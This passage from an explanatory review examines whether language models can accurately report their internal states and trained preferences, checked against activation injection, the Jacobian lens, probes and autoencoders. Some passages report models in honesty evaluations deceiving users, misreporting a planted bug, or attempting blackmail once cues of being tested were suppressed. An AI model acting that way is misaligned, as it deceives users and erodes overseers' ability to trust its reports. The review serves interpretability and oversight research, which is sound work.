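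When they could choose only between an injected thought and nothing, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B detected some injections and raised very few false alarms, as in Lindsey's results. But they also classified many gaslight trials as injections. That could be a reasonable choice when neither option fits, so Singh and colleagues repeated the test with "the text was manipulated" as a third option. Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B, which had largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options, also failed with three.

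Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found similar confusion in their Qwen model. In some trials they told it, truthfully, that they had altered its activations, and in others they told it, falsely, that they had fine-tuned its weights. The model detected injections about equally well under either description.

These models' reports therefore track some kind of irregularity, and a report of "injection" is poor evidence that anyone has altered the activations. Whether this counts against introspection depends on how introspection is defined. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, argue that noticing an internal anomaly is introspective access if the report depends on the internal change and is not just a direct translation of it into words. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents its own state as a state, but they accept that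 a system could do this without knowing where the state came from. Similarly, a person may correctly report a tune in their head without knowing whether they heard it that morning or made it up.

### Does injection just make models say yes?

Adding a large vector to a model's activations may disturb its answers to many kinds of questions. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model than Lindsey's. They measured how far an injection shifted the scores behind the model's next-token probabilities from "no" towards "yes". In the strongest case, the shift was 3.19 points when they asked about an injected thought and 3.22 points when they asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The two shifts were almost identical across all 40 combinations of layer and strength. If they had looked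 only at the question about injection, and corrected for the model's usual preference for "no", they would have credited it with detecting injections with 97% accuracy.

Larger models seem less prone to this bias toward answering "yes". Lindsey found no rise in "yes" answers when he asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions under injection, and Lederman and Mahowald found very little on most of their unrelated questions. But Lederman and Mahowald also asked absurd questions in the same format as the real one, including the mention of a 50% chance. At one of the better settings, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials to feel that it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect injected thoughts in 30 to 60% of trials at comparable settings, so the bias may account for a good part of those claims, but not all of them.

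They also showed Qwen a transcript and asked whether the other model in it had received an injection. At many layers, Qwen said yes about as often as it did about itself, though it had no evidence either way. At some early layers it said yes much more often about itself, and in an earlier version of their paper they took this gap as evidence that the model had direct access to its own states. But when they rewrote the long transcript prompt to be about Qwen, its yes answers at those layers became just as rare as those about the other model. The gap seemed to come from the length of the prompt, so they lost confidence in their interpretation.

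### Which sentence was altered?

To avoid the bias towards "yes", Hahami and colleagues showed Llama ten numbered sentences, injected a vector while it read one of them, and asked which sentence contained the injected thought. A general push towards "yes" can't favour one sentence over another. They also moved the injection through all ten positions, so a preference for a particular number could not raise the model's average accuracy. Llama chose the correct sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When they injected vectors into two sentences at different strengths, it picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

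So even this small model can report something true about its activations that isn't in the text. But it succeeded only when the injection was in the earliest layers, whereas Lindsey's models did best with injections two thirds of the way through the model. The two tests may measure different abilities.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, examined how hard the sentence task is. They tested versions of OLMo 3 32B from throughout its training, using nine sentences instead of ten and altering one by adding a vector four times as large as a typical activation. They trained a *linear probe*, a very simple classifier, to identify the altered sentence from the activations at the last token, and compared its accuracy with that of the model's own answers.

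| Version of the model | Layer of injection | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens of training | First | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| After all pretraining | First | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| After all pretraining | Seventh | 83.1% | 37.7% |

Guessing would give 11.1%. So very early in training, a simple classifier could already read the location from the activations, while the model itself reported it no better than chance. The model learned to report the location later, without any post-training.

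The trace didn't depend on training. Before training began, a probe could locate the injection 37% of the time. In networks with random weights and a stronger injection, a probe located it 32% of the time just after the list of sentences and 22% of the time after another 256 tokens of unrelated text. A large disturbance evidently spreads to later tokens because of how these networks are built.

A model can succeed at this task just by learning to turn an obvious trace of the injection into a number. Its report is grounded, since moving the injection changes the answer, but it requires very little access to the rest of the computation. Similarly, a person who can say which arm you pinched may still be wrong about why he took his job. Rubin and colleagues don't claim that their result rules out introspection, and they haven't shown that the model uses the same trace as the probe. Failures also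 need cautious interpretation, because the same model did far worse when they injected at a different layer (last row of the table).

### From disturbance to answer

Several teams have looked inside models for the steps between an injection and a report. Macar and colleagues studied Gemma 3 27B by breaking its activity down into *features*, patterns that tend to respond to particular kinds of text. Some features in the later layers push the model to answer "no". These "gates" are most active when there is no injection, so the model denies by default. An injection activates many weaker features in earlier layers, which suppress the gates. When Macar and colleagues reset the gates to their normal level during injections, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The model could still often name the concept if they began its reply with a claim that it had detected one. This suggests, as Lederman and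 Mahowald's results do, that detecting a concept and naming it mostly rely on different mechanisms.

This account also makes a simple bias towards "yes" a less likely explanation. If some vectors led the model to report a thought only because they pointed in a "yes" direction, the opposite vectors should push it towards "no". Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between their vectors in both directions. In 23% of pairs, the model reported a thought for both directions.

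Models gained the ability to tell injections from control trials during post-training. Models that had only been pretrained claimed injections about as often on control trials as on real ones. In OLMo 3.1 32B, training on example replies didn't help, but training on pairs of better and worse replies cut false alarms to nearly zero, and the model still detected some injections. Post-training also suppressed part of this ability. When Macar and colleagues removed from Gemma's activations a direction that makes it refuse harmful requests, detection of fairly weak injections rose from 11% to 64%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7%.

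Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found something similar when they calculated which answer their Qwen model would have given if processing had stopped at each layer. After an injection, the probability of "yes" climbed to nearly 100% around layer 60 of 64, then dropped steeply in the last two or three layers. When they simply asked about an injection, the final probability was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. Anyone reading only the replies would have concluded that the model noticed nothing. When they added a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, the probability rose to 39.9% after an injection and only 0.8% without one.

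The effect of such documents is inconsistent, however. In Llama 3.3 70B, the same document reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%, which is worse than guessing. Injection also shifted Qwen's answers by up to 26 percentage points on questions that many people get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. So part of what looks like hidden detection may be general uncertainty.

Zou and colleagues distinguished whether a model reports an injection from where it places the injection. They gave three smaller models ten labelled words, injected a vector at one word or at none, and asked for the label of the injected word, or "none". They then looked for the responsible attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. In each model, a set of 32 "gate heads" (different components from the gates that Macar and colleagues found) strongly influenced whether it reported any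 position. One or two "router heads" in a later layer helped determine which position it named.

To confirm the division, the researchers copied the gate heads' activity from a trial with an injection at one word and the router heads' activity from a trial with the injection at another. The models named the router heads' word in 38 to 40% of trials and the gate heads' word in 3 to 5%. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their normal activity, the models tended to answer "none" even though the router heads still carried the location. As in the other two studies, a model could have the information and still answer that nothing had happened.

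Zou and colleagues also found that their models could not locate random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors. They take this as evidence that the models respond to what was injected and not to just any disturbance. But the comparison favours the concepts, because the researchers had selected from a large vocabulary the 300 concepts that each model located best, and had not selected the random vectors this way. Rubin and colleagues didn't select their concepts this way, and found a much smaller difference. When they injected vectors in the seventh layer, OLMo located 43% of concept vectors and 33% of random ones.

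### From planted thoughts to ordinary goals

Injection has established that some of a model's statements about itself depend on its internal state and not only on the text, which conversation with the model could never establish. It is much less clear that this is also true of statements about goals and reasons.

Macar and colleagues describe detection as recognising that an internal state doesn't fit its context. A concept of bread, for example, doesn't fit a conversation about experiments. But a goal that a model acquired in training would be present in every conversation where it mattered, and would be part of what the model normally does. A mechanism that responds to anomalies might therefore not respond to it. Even if it did, the evidence so far suggests that models are worst at saying what they have noticed, which is what a developer would need to know.

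Training might help models detect injected concepts. Macar and colleagues added a single trained vector to Gemma, which raised detection of concepts not used in training by 75 percentage points without causing false alarms. They also cite work by Rivera and Africa, who fine-tuned models to detect up to 95.5% of injections and name 71.2% of new concepts. But these gains are on the task the models were trained for, and the self-prediction studies give little reason to expect them to carry over to different questions. Rubin and colleagues raise a further risk, citing Tang and colleagues' finding that a model can report an internal signal accurately by relying on something that only correlates with it. Tang's team also found that training on interventions makes this less common, so injection may be more useful for training than for testing.

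Denials are the greatest difficulty in asking models about hidden goals. In the main setting used by Macar and colleagues, Gemma detected about 39% of injections and never raised a false alarm. If half of all trials contain an injection, a "yes" is close to conclusive, but a "no" only lowers the chance of an injection from 50% to 38% (0.61 / 1.61). A developer who gets a "no" about a hidden goal knows even less, because she has no figure for how often a model with such a goal would answer "yes".

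## Comparing a model's reports with measurements of its internal states

Injecting a concept gives an experimenter a known answer to check a report against, but it also puts the model in a state it would not otherwise be in. Researchers can instead measure a state that arises in normal conversation and compare it with what the model reports. Lutz similarly compared people's reports of readiness with EEG recordings, but he could not change the brain activity to see whether the reports changed with it. With a language model, researchers can also change the measured state and check whether the reports follow.

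### Moods rated from 0 to 9

Martorell and Bianchi did both in their study of a small Llama model, in which separate copies rated the model's state after each turn of 40 conversations. They asked about wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity, and needed a measure of each that did not come from the ratings. For wellbeing, they had the model answer 20 or so neutral questions, such as how photosynthesis works, once under instructions that made it act happy and once under instructions that made it act sad. Then they subtracted one set of activations from the other:

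direction = average activation when "happy" − average activation when "sad"

The *probe score* for a reply is how far its activations point in this direction.

The ratings correlated with the probe scores at 0.76 for interest, 0.68 for wellbeing, 0.51 for impulsivity and 0.40 for focus. Correlations with random directions ranged from −0.11 to 0.17. Ratings and probe scores could correlate just because both drift over a conversation, so the researchers also looked at each turn separately. For every state except focus, the correlation was already clear at the first turn.

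These figures all use the probability-weighted average of the digits, not the digit the model would write. Across conversations, the written digit took between 1.1 and 3.9 different values on average, and for focus it was the same in every conversation from the fourth turn on. Strictly speaking, the weighted average is another measurement of the model's internals, not a report. But a user could approximate it by asking a hundred copies of the model, each sampling its digit from those probabilities, and averaging the answers.

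For the causal test, the researchers added each direction to the activations at several strengths. Ratings rose by between 1.5 and 3.2 points for wellbeing, interest and focus, and by about half a point for impulsivity, from the strongest negative steering to the strongest positive. The ratings therefore depend on whatever the directions represent, but it is less certain that the directions represent moods. The researchers found the "happy" direction by having the model write like a happy assistant, and a model steered toward that direction might give a high wellbeing rating as part of the role. Martorell and Bianchi accept that a probe may mix mood with persona or style. One useful control would be to ask the steered model how happy someone else is.

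In a larger Llama model, the correlations reached 0.93 for wellbeing and 0.96 for interest, but were slightly negative for focus and near zero for impulsivity. Steering this model towards one end of the impulsivity scale moved its ratings towards the other end, as did steering the smallest model on focus. The researchers left these two cases out when they averaged over model sizes, since the probes might have been faulty. They may well have been, but it is circular to use the reports to choose which probes to trust and then use those probes to check the reports. A model that reliably reported a state backwards would be excluded from the average. The same problem arises when researchers use reports and brain data to constrain each other, and in both cases the remedy is a third measure. For impulsivity, it could be whether the steered model acts with less planning.

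### The Jacobian lens

Martorell and Bianchi chose four states and built a probe for each. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) instead looked for everything inside a model that the model could put into words. They used their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, which Anthropic published in July 2026.

Suppose you slightly change one number in an activation halfway through the model. The numbers in the final layer will then change too, both at that token and at later ones, and with them the probabilities of the words the model might write. A *Jacobian* is a table of these effects, showing how much each final number moves per unit of change in each earlier number. A table made from a single text would mostly reflect what the model was doing with a concept in that text. The researchers therefore averaged over 1,000 texts,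 which leaves the model's general tendency:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and t′ is the same token or any later one. To read an activation, they multiply it by this table and then apply the model's own final step:

word probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J_ℓ × h_ℓ))

W converts a final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, *norm* rescales the numbers, and *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later.

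Each word also has its own vector. In a simplified example with no rescaling, activations have only two numbers. Raising the first number by one adds 3 to the score for "soccer" and 1 to the score for "rugby", while raising the second by one adds 1 and 3. The vectors are therefore (3, 1) for "soccer" and (1, 3) for "rugby". An activation of (6, 2), which is twice the "soccer" vector, scores 20 for "soccer" and 12 for "rugby". Swapping the two words replaces it with (2, 6), twice the "rugby" vector, which scores 12 for "soccer" and 20 for "rugby".

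Real models have more words in their vocabulary than numbers in an activation, so combining enough of these vectors could produce any activation. The *J-space* is therefore limited to activations that are sums of positive multiples of a few vectors, usually no more than 25. Any activation can be split into a J-space part, the closest such sum, and a remainder. The lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few it shows little more than the next word.

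### From soccer to rugby

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens gave "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the "Soccer" vector for the "Rugby" vector, the model answered "Rugby".

They acknowledge that the way they built the lens makes some such link likely, because they had picked out the "Rugby" vector for making the model say "Rugby". For a harder test, they made concept vectors without the lens, using Lindsey's method, and split each one into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part typically held only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance. They then repeated the swap with each part. They did the same with questions that need an unstated intermediate step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. For that question, the lens showed "spider", and swapping in "ant" changed the answer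 from 8 to 6.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: new item among the five likeliest words | Two-step questions: matching answer became the likeliest |
|---|---|---|
| The lens's own word vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of a separately made vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of that vector | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held at its normal value | 0% | 6% |

The last row suggests that even the remainder's small effect occurred because later layers wrote the concept back into the J-space. But the researchers scaled all the swaps to the same size, which greatly magnified the J-space part relative to the remainder. The table therefore shows the effects of equal-sized swaps, not how much each part contributes at its natural size.

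### States a model uses without reporting them

If reports depend on such a small part of a model's activity, they may miss much of what guides its behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with a passage in Spanish. After they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model reported that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. Yet when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

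A second experiment used line length in text, which a model has to track to know where to start a new line. While the model was continuing a passage, it broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed that answer to 65 but did not change where the model broke its lines.

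The model could report the length once asked, but its report seems to have drawn on a different copy of the information from the one that set the line breaks. A report can therefore be accurate and based on a real internal state without being based on the state that produced the behaviour. A developer who asks a model why it did something needs a report based on the state that produced the behaviour, and showing that the answer depends on *some* matching state does not establish this.

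Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the paper. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache compare this selectivity to the limits of human introspection. They argue that people can introspect mainly on slow, step-by-step thinking and often invent explanations for the rest, as in choice blindness. They suspect that models are similar, and cite the Claude model that added numbers using one method but described another. However, they say the evidence is not yet sufficient.

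Dehaene and Naccache developed the theory that inspired the study. It holds that the brain makes a small selection of information available to many processes at once, in a *global workspace*, and that this availability makes the information conscious. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences, and their tests of reports don't depend on the answer. Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark but list important differences from people, including that the model lacks a body, lasting memories of past events, and brain-like activity that sustains itself without input. They also asked for evidence that a model monitors itself. In one experiment that might provide it, the researchers told the model not to think about something while it copied out a sentence. The word "damn" appeared in the lens in 82% of trials, compared with 30% in a version of the model without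 post-training. The model may have noticed its own failure, or the word may have been a response to the instruction itself. It is hard to tell which, because the forbidden concept appeared in nearly every trial, leaving hardly any successes to compare with.

A state may be present even when the lens does not detect it. The lens can identify only single-token concepts, so "prompt injection" (hostile instructions hidden in a text) shows up as two separate words, and other multi-token concepts may not show up at all. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a kind of misbehaviour might become so well practised that it no longer passes through the J-space.

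### Training the reporter

If a model reasons with representations of what it might say, then teaching it to say different things could change its reasoning even when nobody asks it to speak. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5. They stopped the model partway through each of ten thousand tasks and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" While the model answered, its context included principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The researchers then trained the model to produce these answers without the principles, but didn't train it to carry out the tasks.

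They then tested the model without interrupting it. In one test, it had to write a progress report in a scenario where an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted one. In the other, it played a professional role with hidden instructions to deceive the user. Graders scored dishonesty from 0 to 1.

| Test | Before training | After training | After training, with ethics words removed from the J-space |
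|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on the planted bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Role with instructions to deceive | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared in the lens while the model read the test material. Removing them undid most of the improvement in the first test and about half in the second. But in the second test, removing such words also raised the untrained model's dishonesty score from 0.38 to 0.48, so part of that effect was not due to the training.

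Training can make a model's reports more accurate, or it can change what there is to report. Here it changed what there was to report. Nobody had tried to improve accuracy, because the model learned answers that expressed what a conscientious agent would think at that point, rather than descriptions of what it had been computing. Afterwards the model behaved more like such an agent. If it now said, when interrupted, that it was thinking about honesty, this might well be true because the training had made it true, but it would not be evidence about the model before training.

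Lutz and Thompson considered it an advantage that training enriches experience. For a developer checking a model for hidden motives, such a change would be a problem, because she wants to know about the motives the model already has. Unlike a researcher studying people, she can keep a copy of the model from before the training, give both copies the same tasks, and measure the same states in each. If the trained copy's reports have moved closer to states that stayed the same, its reporting has improved. Training has changed the states themselves if they have moved towards the reports.

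Steering can also make it hard to tell whether a model has become better at reporting its states or has clearer states to report. When Martorell and Bianchi steered their model towards "focused", its wellbeing ratings matched the wellbeing probe much more closely. The probe accounted for 0.30 of the variation in the ratings at the strongest push away from "focused" and 0.76 at the strongest push towards it. But the probe scores also became more varied, so the model may have had a clearer state to report.

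### A lens built from what the model can say

Gurnee and colleagues selected their vectors for their effect on what a model says, then found that these vectors have unusually strong effects on what it says and does. They offered the vectors' wide influence inside the model as evidence of a shared workspace. In a commentary, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, reply that we should expect a method that looks for vectors with large effects on later text to find influential ones, even if each works in a different way. They accept that some of a model's representations are specially available for report and reasoning, but are not yet convinced that these form a single system.

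The two-step questions are the best answer to the charge of circularity. The researchers chose the "spider" vector because it makes the model say "spider", and that doesn't guarantee that replacing it with "ant" will make the model say "6". Swapping the intermediate concept also worked in earlier layers than swapping the answer did, which is evidence against the objection that the "spider" vector already contains some "8". Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind studying the internals of language models, finds this persuasive in his commentary. His own replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B was less clear. The effect on reports was weak, and in two-step questions swapping the answer always worked at least as well as swapping the intermediate concept. He suspects that his questions were too easy. His attempts to replicate the poetry and arithmetic results failed, perhaps because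 of his own errors or the model's weaker abilities.

Even if the lens finds something real, it is not an independent check on a model's reports. If a model says it was thinking about soccer and the lens gives "soccer", the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both results depend on the model's tendency to say "soccer". As with the three measures of readiness, agreement is weak evidence when the errors have a common source. Training could create such a source. If developers trained a model never to say that it was biased, they might also weaken the vector for "bias". The lens output would then match the model's denial even if the model still favoured one side.

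Disagreement between a model's report and a measurement is more informative than agreement. Gurnee and colleagues found which of two debatable options Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred, then began its reply with the other one. In 88% of cases, the model went on to argue for the option they had written. Yet "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens just after that option, far more so than after the preferred option or a factual error. The lens evidently picks up more than what the model is about to say. The word can't show what the objection was, or even that there was one, but a developer can use it to decide where to look. Nanda recommends using the lens to suggest explanations that other methods can test, and expects it to produce many false positives.

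Nanda is also wary of experiments that remove words from the J-space while a model writes at length. When Gurnee and colleagues removed words such as "fake" and "scenario" during a test that tempts a model to blackmail someone, the model almost stopped writing that the situation was a test, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none. They conclude that recognising the test had helped to keep the model honest. But the removal also made the model less likely to write those words, so its behaviour may have changed partly because the text it was continuing no longer included a sentence like "this is a test".

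The line-length experiment largely avoids these problems because its evidence doesn't depend on the lens. Anyone can count the characters to find the actual line length, and the places where the model breaks its lines indicate what information it used. Few of the states that developers care about are as easy to count.

### Descriptions that identify without explaining

The lens produces only lists of words. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear, but nothing shows how the model relates them. *Natural language autoencoders*, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, produce sentences instead. They consist of two modified copies of the model. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a short description. The other, the reconstructor, reads the description and tries to recreate the activation. Training rewards the pair for getting close to the original,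 and the usual score is

share recovered = 1 − (error of the reconstruction / error of always guessing the average activation)

For three Claude models, the score was between about 0.6 and 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this score is the wrong measure of whether a description explains an activation. To recreate an activation, the reconstructor only needs a description that identifies it. Suppose the verbalizer writes "the model suspects a test" whenever a prompt is laid out like an exam. The reconstructor can learn which activation goes with that sentence and recreate it perfectly, even if the sentence is false. The rest of the training doesn't require true descriptions either. The developers first train the verbalizer on Claude's summaries of the text before each activation, then penalise it for straying far from the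 style of those summaries. This keeps the descriptions readable, but it may also encourage the verbalizer to describe what the model has read instead of what the model is doing.

The critique applies to the score, but Anthropic did not rely on the score alone. In one test, a description said that the model planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse", ran both descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This test is a check independent of the score, because the poem might not have changed. Šekrst and Geld accept that such tests show a causal link between the state and the behaviour, but deny that the tests show what kind of state it is. When Anthropic edited a description from "even numbers are rewarded" to "penalized", the model's choices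 changed, but they would also have changed if the edit had acted like a new instruction rather than a new belief.

A developer might use a verbalizer's descriptions of a model's internal states to check what the model says about itself. But the verbalizer is a copy of the same model and has the same learned habits of self-description, so it may make the same mistakes. Even if both say that the model believes it is being tested, the internal state might only be a response to an artificial-looking prompt. To tell these possibilities apart, the developer would need cases where only one applies, such as a test that looks real and a genuine request that looks artificial.

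## Reports about goals: models trained to have known preferences

A goal lasts, unlike an injected concept, which disappears as soon as the experimenter stops adding the vector. Here *goal* means a disposition that explains a model's choices across many situations, whether or not the model ever mentions it. For example, a traveller who keeps giving up comfort for a lower fare has the goal of saving money, and an observer can estimate how strong that goal is from how much comfort he gives up. Behaviour can therefore provide a ground truth for reports about goals, which reports of passing states lack.

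But a model could describe an ordinary goal correctly by guessing. For example, a model that prefers quiet flats could guess that it does, because most people prefer them and its training text is full of people saying so. Researchers have therefore trained models to have arbitrary preferences that nobody could guess, and then asked the models about them.

### Teaching preferences through choices

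In a simple 2025 experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risk-seeking decisions, then asked them to describe their predisposition when deciding between two lotteries. Lindsey recounts that the models answered "Risk-seeking". According to *Internal experience machines*, models could also describe a trained habit of steering users towards saying certain words. These reports are coarse, though, and a model guessing between "risk-seeking" and "risk-averse" would be right half the time.

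In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked models to report their preferences as numbers instead. They invented 100 characters, each facing one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes. For each character, the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, and the character always chose the option with the higher weighted score. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without stating the weights. In fresh conversations, they showed the model two new options and asked how heavily it was weighting each attribute, without letting it choose. The model could not see its earlier choices, so it could not work out the weights from them.

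Suppose the character is Gregor Samsa and he is choosing a washing machine. The utility of a machine is

U = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + p₄s₄ + p₅s₅

where each *p* is a weight and each *s* is the machine's position within that attribute's range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. With these invented weights, Samsa likes noise and dislikes large machines:

| Attribute and range | Weight | Machine A | Machine B |
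|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 40–80 decibels | 60 | 70 dB: 60 × 0.75 = 45 | 50 dB: 60 × 0.25 = 15 |
| Price, $300–$1,100 | −40 | $500: −40 × 0.25 = −10 | $900: −40 × 0.75 = −30 |
| Capacity, 4–12 kg | −100 | 8 kg: −100 × 0.5 = −50 | 6 kg: −100 × 0.25 = −25 |
| Water per wash, 40–80 litres | 20 | 60 litres: 20 × 0.5 = 10 | 50 litres: 20 × 0.25 = 5 |
| Warranty, 0–10 years | 80 | 2 years: 80 × 0.2 = 16 | 5 years: 80 × 0.5 = 40 |
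| Utility | | 11 | 5 |

Samsa chooses machine A. A model trained on his choices may not learn exactly these weights, so the researchers estimate what it did learn. They have it choose between many new pairs and fit a *logistic regression*:

log(P(A) / P(B)) = b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃ + b₄d₄ + b₅d₅

P(A) is the probability that the model chooses A, and each *d* is the difference between the two machines on one attribute. For noise in this example, *d* is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The regression finds the values of *b* that make the model's choices most likely. If the model tends to choose the louder machine when the two are otherwise similar, *b* for noise will be positive. Only the relative sizes of these values matter here, so they can be rescaled to make the largest 100 or −100.

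| Attribute | Weight in training | Recovered from choices | Model's report | Common-sense guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 50 | 40 | −80 |
| Price | −40 | −30 | −60 | −100 |
| Capacity | −100 | −100 | −70 | 60 |
| Water per wash | 20 | 10 | 30 | −40 |
| Warranty | 80 | 90 | 60 | 70 |

The report should be compared with the recovered weights, because they describe what the model does. In this example, the correlation with those weights is 0.93 for the report and −0.03 for the common-sense guess, even though the guess is correct about Samsa valuing a long warranty.

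In the experiment, the weights that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learned correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the ones in training, so both models had learned the preferences well. Their reports correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 and 0.50. Reports from the original models, without the fine-tuning, correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01, which rules out common sense as the explanation. A correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation in the weights unexplained. For comparison, Plunkett and colleagues cite 0.80 as the highest correlation found when people report weights of this kind.

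A sceptic could object that the models learned facts about Macbeth rather than about themselves. The training examples told the model to imagine it was Macbeth and gave his choice. The model may have learned that Macbeth likes low ceilings and used this both to choose for him and to describe him. Its report would then be based on whatever guides the choices, but would involve no more introspection than an answer about a character in a play. Betley's experiments are less open to this objection because they asked models about their own predispositions. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that their models introspected. They accept that learning to choose by certain weights may, as a side effect, have taught the models to state those weights.

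### Choosing well before reporting well

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on open models to look for the mechanism. They call a report "introspection" only if it is both accurate and grounded. Using the same kind of characters, they trained *adapters*, small sets of extra weights attached to a model whose original weights stay fixed. They trained the adapters only on choices and tested Qwen3-32B at several points during training.

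| Point in training | Correlation of choices with the trained preferences | Correlation of reports with choices |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well long before it could report what its choices were based on. Accurate reports emerged even though nothing in the training rewarded them. Between the two checkpoints, the model's choices improved modestly, while its reports went from nearly useless to fairly good. Someone who looked only at the choices could not have known that the reports had improved so much.

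Smaller Qwen3 models also learned to choose well, but their reports did not recover in the same way. The reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended up negatively correlated with their choices, and Atkinson and colleagues cannot fully explain why. When the 32-billion-parameter model could reason before reporting, its reports stayed comparatively accurate throughout training, perhaps because it could imagine some choices and infer the weights from them. The researchers tested this on only one training run.

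To find out what had changed between the two checkpoints, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from more and more of the model's 64 layers and checked when its choices stopped following the preferences. This happened five or six layers earlier in the later checkpoint, so the preferences seemed to have moved to earlier layers. They suggest that a model's existing machinery for putting things into words can use a preference only if it is available early enough. A preference that first appears in a late layer can still affect a choice between A and B, but too late to shape a description.

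If they are right, forcing a model to store its preferences in early layers should improve its reports. Training all 40 layers of Qwen3-14B produced poor reports, but training only the first 10, 15 or 20 produced much better ones. Training only later layers gave correlations of about zero or below, so the improvement did not come just from training fewer weights. The delay did not recur in Gemma 4 31B, where reports in each run either improved along with choices or stayed poor. But the Gemma adapter with accurate reports did store its preferences in earlier layers.

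### Looking for a shared cause

These experiments suggested a way to test whether a report is grounded without checking whether it is true. If a model's choices and reports come from the same stored preference, the same parts of the model should affect both.

Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of small new adapters, each pair on the choices of one new character. They added one adapter from each pair to the early checkpoint and the other to the late one. All 64 models chose well. The correlation between reports and choices was below 0.3 in the models built on the early checkpoint and above 0.9 in those built on the late one.

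For each model, the researchers turned the new adapter up from off to fully on in small steps and estimated how much each part of it contributed to the change in the model's output. They did this once while the model was choosing and once while it was reporting, then compared the two lists of scores using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when the lists are in proportion and 0 when they have nothing in common. For example, if three parts scored 4, 3 and 0 for choosing, reporting scores of 8, 6 and 0 would give a similarity of 1, and reporting scores of 0, 0 and 5 would give 0.

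The similarity averaged 0.34 in the models with accurate reports and 0.08 in the others (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.16 to 0.36). The new adapter mattered most at layer 38 for both tasks in the accurate models, but in the inaccurate ones it mattered most at layer 38 for reports and layer 49 for choices. The researchers then tested the models on one task with only the parts that mattered most for the other task switched on. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the inaccurate ones to recover a given share of the adapter's effect.

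The test addresses a problem found in the line-length experiment on Claude, in which the model's answer drew on one copy of the information and its behaviour drew on another. It also works without anyone reading the report. The calculation would be the same if the preferences were in code or in a language nobody speaks.

However, every accurate model in the comparison was built on the late checkpoint and every inaccurate one on the early checkpoint, so the similarity score might reflect some other effect of longer training. Atkinson and colleagues avoided this problem in one analysis by using only the early checkpoint and testing whether the model reported more accurately on those of the 100 characters with higher similarity scores. It did, but the correlation was weak (0.20), with a confidence interval that barely excludes zero.

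The scores of accurate and inaccurate models also overlap too much to judge a single model. The accurate models' scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so many of these models scored no higher than a typical inaccurate one. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but do not come from the preferences they describe. They consider a high score sufficient evidence that a report is accurate, which seems too strong, because the test is better suited to showing that a report depends on the preference than that it is true. If a model had learned to reverse the sign of every weight it reported, its choices and reports would presumably still share their source, and it would score high even though every reported weight had the wrong sign.

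It is not yet known whether these findings apply to goals more complicated than five weights added together. A weight on ceiling height involves no planning and gives a model no reason to hide it.

### Pushing choices and self-descriptions apart
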